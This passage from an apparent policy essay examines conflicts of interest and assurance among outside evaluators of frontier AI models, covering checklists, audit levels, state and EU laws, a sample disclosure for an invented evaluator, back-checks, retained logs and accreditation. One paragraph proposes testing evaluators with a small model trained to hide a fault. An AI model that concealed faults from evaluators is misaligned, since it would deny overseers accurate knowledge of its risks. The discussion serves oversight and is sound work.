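AEF-1 is also weaker on competitors. It doesn't expressly stop a rival from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's shareholding. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, it could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that a report will be too lenient. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The panels that write American heart-disease guidelines have a possible rule for such cases. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote.

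Most of these gaps would be easy to close by adding questions to the checklist. Bak-Coleman goes further and describes the evaluations as captured, but none of the examples shows that a conflict changed a finding.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets a higher standard than AEF-1. Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors define an audit as a rigorous outside check, using non-public information, of a developer's practices and its safety and security claims. They sort audits into four levels. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business if audits became common.

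| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, recommended as a minimum for all frontier AI |
| 2 | See more non-public information and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take still fewer of the company's statements on trust | Not yet feasible |
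| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Most outside assessments didn't reach the first level, because they relied on public information and products. When developers gave more access, they usually negotiated a separate contract each time, rarely published its terms, and had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some evaluators have since had much better access, such as the six that spent four months at OpenAI. That sounds closer to level 2, but an evaluator studying one type of risk isn't auditing the whole company.

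The paper proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It would also require a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. This would cover the recent employees that AEF-1's checklist misses, though it could keep scarce experts out of work they do well.

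An audit's conclusions would also lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. If a developer weakened a safeguard a month after the audit, for example, it could no longer cite the result as current.

### What the law requires

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Most existing rules let developers decide whether to use an outside evaluator. The main exception is an Illinois law that requires audits starting in 2028.

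| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | Must developers use outsiders? | What it asks of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Signatories promise to, with exceptions | Expertise, security and confidentiality |
| California SB 53 | In force | No, but large developers must report how far outsiders were involved | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Nothing |
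| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | No | State approval by 2028 for those that want official status |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | No | Registration with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | No | State approval, for up to five evaluators in a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Competence and financial independence |

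Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that skip evaluations required by the EU's AI Act, but the Act lets developers do these evaluations themselves. Developers can help show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code of Practice, which commits them to using qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The Code also calls for appropriate access for outside evaluators, but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

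Official guidance adds some detail but creates no new duties. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence. An international network of government institutes has finished its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, according to AISI, the UK institute.

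Kalkar and colleagues list the US state laws on outside evaluators up to October 2026. Under SB 813, California will give official status to organisations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers don't have to hire them. The Illinois law does create a market for audits, but its effect will depend largely on the meaning of "financially independent". If the phrase only rules out ownership ties, a developer could still choose its auditor and provide most of the auditor's income. If it also rules out large fees, developers will need another way to pay for audits.

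Under Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes an evaluation can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which might help it defend itself. This gives companies a reason to seek evaluation, but it also makes lenient evaluators more valuable to them.

Two federal proposals would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an evaluator licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would help a small evaluator survive a dispute with a rich developer, but it would also protect evaluators who write careless reports.

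### A model disclosure

None of these laws and codes sets out a full disclosure of an evaluator's ties to the developer. The table gives an example for an invented evaluator, Larkfield, which had an income of $8 million last year and has just tested a model for developer A.

| Item | What Larkfield publishes | Influence it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of income | A paid $1.2 million for evaluations, or 15% of income | Fear of losing A's fees |
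| Free access and credits | A gave $600,000 of credits and 12 working days with the model | Dependence that fees don't show, or a rushed test |
| Other services | A pays $400,000 a year for Larkfield's monitoring software | A wish to keep a customer, or to protect its own product |
| Staff interests | Two of 40 staff own shares in A, and neither worked on the test. One tester left A 14 months ago. Nobody is discussing a job there | Personal gain or loyalty |
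| Publication rights | A can redact trade secrets but can't block the report | Pressure to write something A will approve |
| Changes requested | A asked for nine changes. Larkfield accepted five factual corrections and two redactions, and refused to soften two sentences | Influence over the wording |
| Tests planned but not reported | Larkfield planned 14 tests and reported 11. Time ran out for two, and it withheld one as dangerous | Selective reporting |

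Evaluators should disclose the first three items together. A's evaluation fees come to 15% of Larkfield's income, but adding the software raises A's share to 20%. If the credits count as income at full price, A supplies $2.2 million of $8.6 million, or about 26%. An evaluator that disclosed only its fees would make its dependence look much smaller than it is. METR would report no fees, but it would still have an entry for tokens.

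Evaluators should also list publication rights and requested changes separately, because a developer with no veto may still persuade an evaluator to soften its language, and one with a veto may never use it. A count of changes is better than a statement that the developer "reviewed the report for accuracy", though it can't show whether a small edit mattered. Larkfield could publish the two sentences A wanted to soften or, if they contain secrets, let an outside reviewer see both versions. Gartner's log entry on the ServiceNow report would have been much more useful with this information.

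The last item matters because every sentence in a selective report can be accurate. If the model passed the 11 reported tests and would have failed the other three, readers would see a perfect record instead of 11 passes out of 14. Larkfield's explanations may be honest, but readers can't know that the company planned 14 tests unless somebody recorded the plan before the results came in.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a guide to planning AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators register their plans in advance and explain any departures from them. Kalkar and colleagues want something similar. The plan doesn't have to be public. Larkfield could leave a sealed copy with a regulator, or publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. If Larkfield later released a plan with even one word changed, its hash would almost certainly differ from the published one.

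Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. A disclosure could then list every claim and mark the ones nobody tested. But the developer decides what to claim, so a risk it never mentions might not be tested. Larkfield should also list the important risks it didn't examine.

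Confidentiality makes some entries harder to publish, but rarely impossible. The agreement's terms are confidential under OpenAI's contract excerpts, so developers would have to allow the disclosure. If A didn't want competitors to know its exact fee, Larkfield could give a range, such as 10% to 20% of income. Larkfield could also delay the whole disclosure until the model's release, since announcing a test earlier would reveal that the model exists.

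No checklist will catch every conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 can't address evaluators' hope of future access, which may influence them even if nobody mentions it. Larkfield could at least report how often it has worked with A and whether the two are negotiating another job.

### Back-checks and retained logs

An evaluator's disclosures and results would be more believable if someone else checked them. Repeat measurements exposed false reports by pollution auditors in Gujarat, and a second team could likewise repeat an AI evaluator's tests. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum already accepts that outsiders can confirm a developer's evaluations, so applying the same check to outside evaluators would be a small step.

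The second team wouldn't have to repeat everything. Suppose an evaluator reports 200 results, of which 20 are false. If somebody else picks 20 results at random for the second team to rerun, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them is false. If only four of the 200 are false, the chance falls to 35%. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so a single mismatch proves little. The second team would have to repeat each test several times and see whether the differences mostly favour the developer.

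For an unreleased model, the second team could work in the same secure environment as the first, using temporary accounts. It would also need the first team's questions, which have to stay hidden from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from developers because outsiders can't fully trust the results without it. One pilot suggests that such privacy is possible. Staff at Google DeepMind wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

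Questions about weapons are harder to share, even with another evaluator. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and gives developers only summary statistics, not solutions. A government institute with cleared staff could run the back-check and publish only whether the two sets of results agreed. But few organisations could do this work, so the same people might repeatedly check one another.

Logs can show what the first evaluator left out, which a rerun can't. The evaluator should keep every question and answer, the model version, the settings and the grader's decision, including for runs it abandoned. A reviewer could then compare the log with the developer's usage records. If Larkfield reported 11 tests but the records showed testing on 14 separate days, the reviewer would know to ask about the difference. The reviewer would need to compare only dates and totals, so the developer wouldn't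 have to read the questions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists activity logging and escrow, in which a third party stores sensitive notes, among the possible terms of an evaluation contract. It warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. Escrow seems the best option for secret material, because neither the developer nor the evaluator could delete embarrassing entries. But the third party would become an attractive target for hackers, so dangerous model answers might have to stay encrypted, with the key split between two organisations.

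### Accreditation and reviews of conflict rules

Accreditation would test whether an evaluator is competent before anyone relies on its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialists. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving each evaluator only for particular kinds of work, so a team approved to test AI classroom tutors wouldn't automatically be approved to test a model's hacking skills.

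They also suggest adding simulated cases to evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which are simulated, as forensic laboratories sometimes do. In AI, the accrediting body could train a small model to hide a particular fault and see which evaluators find it. The body would know the right answer, which it never does with a real frontier model, and wouldn't need anyone's confidential information. An evaluator that found the planted fault could still miss a subtler one in a much more capable model.

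The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues propose would accept each evaluation it reviewed, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. Early accreditation would therefore have to focus on what reviewers can already check, such as expertise, record-keeping and security.

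An ordinary accounting firm could check compliance with conflict rules without access to a model. It could compare Larkfield's disclosure with its contracts, bank records and staff declarations to confirm that the two shareholders stayed off the project and that A's payments totaled $1.6 million. METR already publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts it can't resolve, so a reviewer would have specific commitments to check.

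METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system of six confidentiality levels that could limit what such a reviewer learns. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know the model exists, and they refer to it by codename. The accountant would need to know which developer was paying, but not what its model could do.

A review of this kind checks whether an evaluator follows its rules, not whether the rules are any good. An evaluator with a narrow rule on employment could pass while its staff negotiated jobs with the developer. The reviewer should therefore also compare the evaluator's rules with those in medicine or accounting and publish the differences.

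### Where people could complain

A complaints office could learn of problems that no audit would find, for example from a tester whose manager removed a paragraph after a call with the developer. Unlike Gartner's ombuds, an AI evaluator's office should report to someone outside management and publish each year how many complaints it received, who made them and how many it upheld.

A 20-person evaluator can't support an office like that, so several could share one. The AI Evaluator Forum could host it, although its members would be paying for investigations of themselves. An accrediting body would be more independent. The office would need a few investigators cleared to see confidential material, and contracts would have to let evaluators' staff talk to those investigators without breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Where the evidence was secret, the office could publish its decision without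 the details.

Developers should be able to use the office too, since an evaluator can be unfairly harsh as well as lenient. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate panel of evaluators hear technical disputes, and that unresolved disputes stay visible in the record.

### Why disclosure may be too weak

Critics of disclosure can cite the coin-jar experiments, in which disclosing a conflict of interest made advice worse. An AI evaluator's readers may have even less use for the information. If a hospital learns that A supplies a quarter of Larkfield's income, there may be no other report on the same unreleased model for it to consult. The hospital also can't work out from the percentage how far to adjust the result.

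Some influences, such as friendships and shared beliefs about AI, are also hard to disclose. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, which describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A long, tidy disclosure attached to a shallow test might have that effect.

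These are good arguments against relying on disclosure alone, but disclosure is still useful. A back-checker needs to know which tests Larkfield planned, and a regulator choosing which evaluations to repeat could start with those where the evaluator gets the most income from the developer. India's disclosure rule for credit-rating agencies helped researchers in a similar way.

### Why heavy rules could drive out small evaluators

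Much of the cost of these checks doesn't depend on the evaluator's size. Suppose accreditation, an outside review, secure storage and a compliance officer cost $500,000 a year. That would take 12.5% of the income of an evaluator earning $4 million, but only 0.25% for one earning $200 million. The small evaluator might close or join a larger firm. Rules meant to protect independence could therefore push out some of the most independent evaluators and leave companies like Accenture, which can afford the checks but do far more other business with developers.

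Small evaluators may also be the only ones with certain skills, and newcomers are less likely to share the habits of established evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore adjust the requirements to an evaluator's size. A small organisation could use detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department.

But if a regulator relies on a five-person team to decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a wrong answer is as dangerous as one from Accenture. It makes more sense to base the checks on the decisions that depend on the result than on the evaluator's size. Every evaluator could publish a disclosure like Larkfield's, since it already has nearly all the information. Back-checks and full log reviews could be limited to evaluations that affect a release or a legal decision, and a random sample of the rest.

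If an evaluator has to pay for checks on its own results, a small team may avoid the most important work. A pooled fund with money set aside for repeat tests would prevent this.
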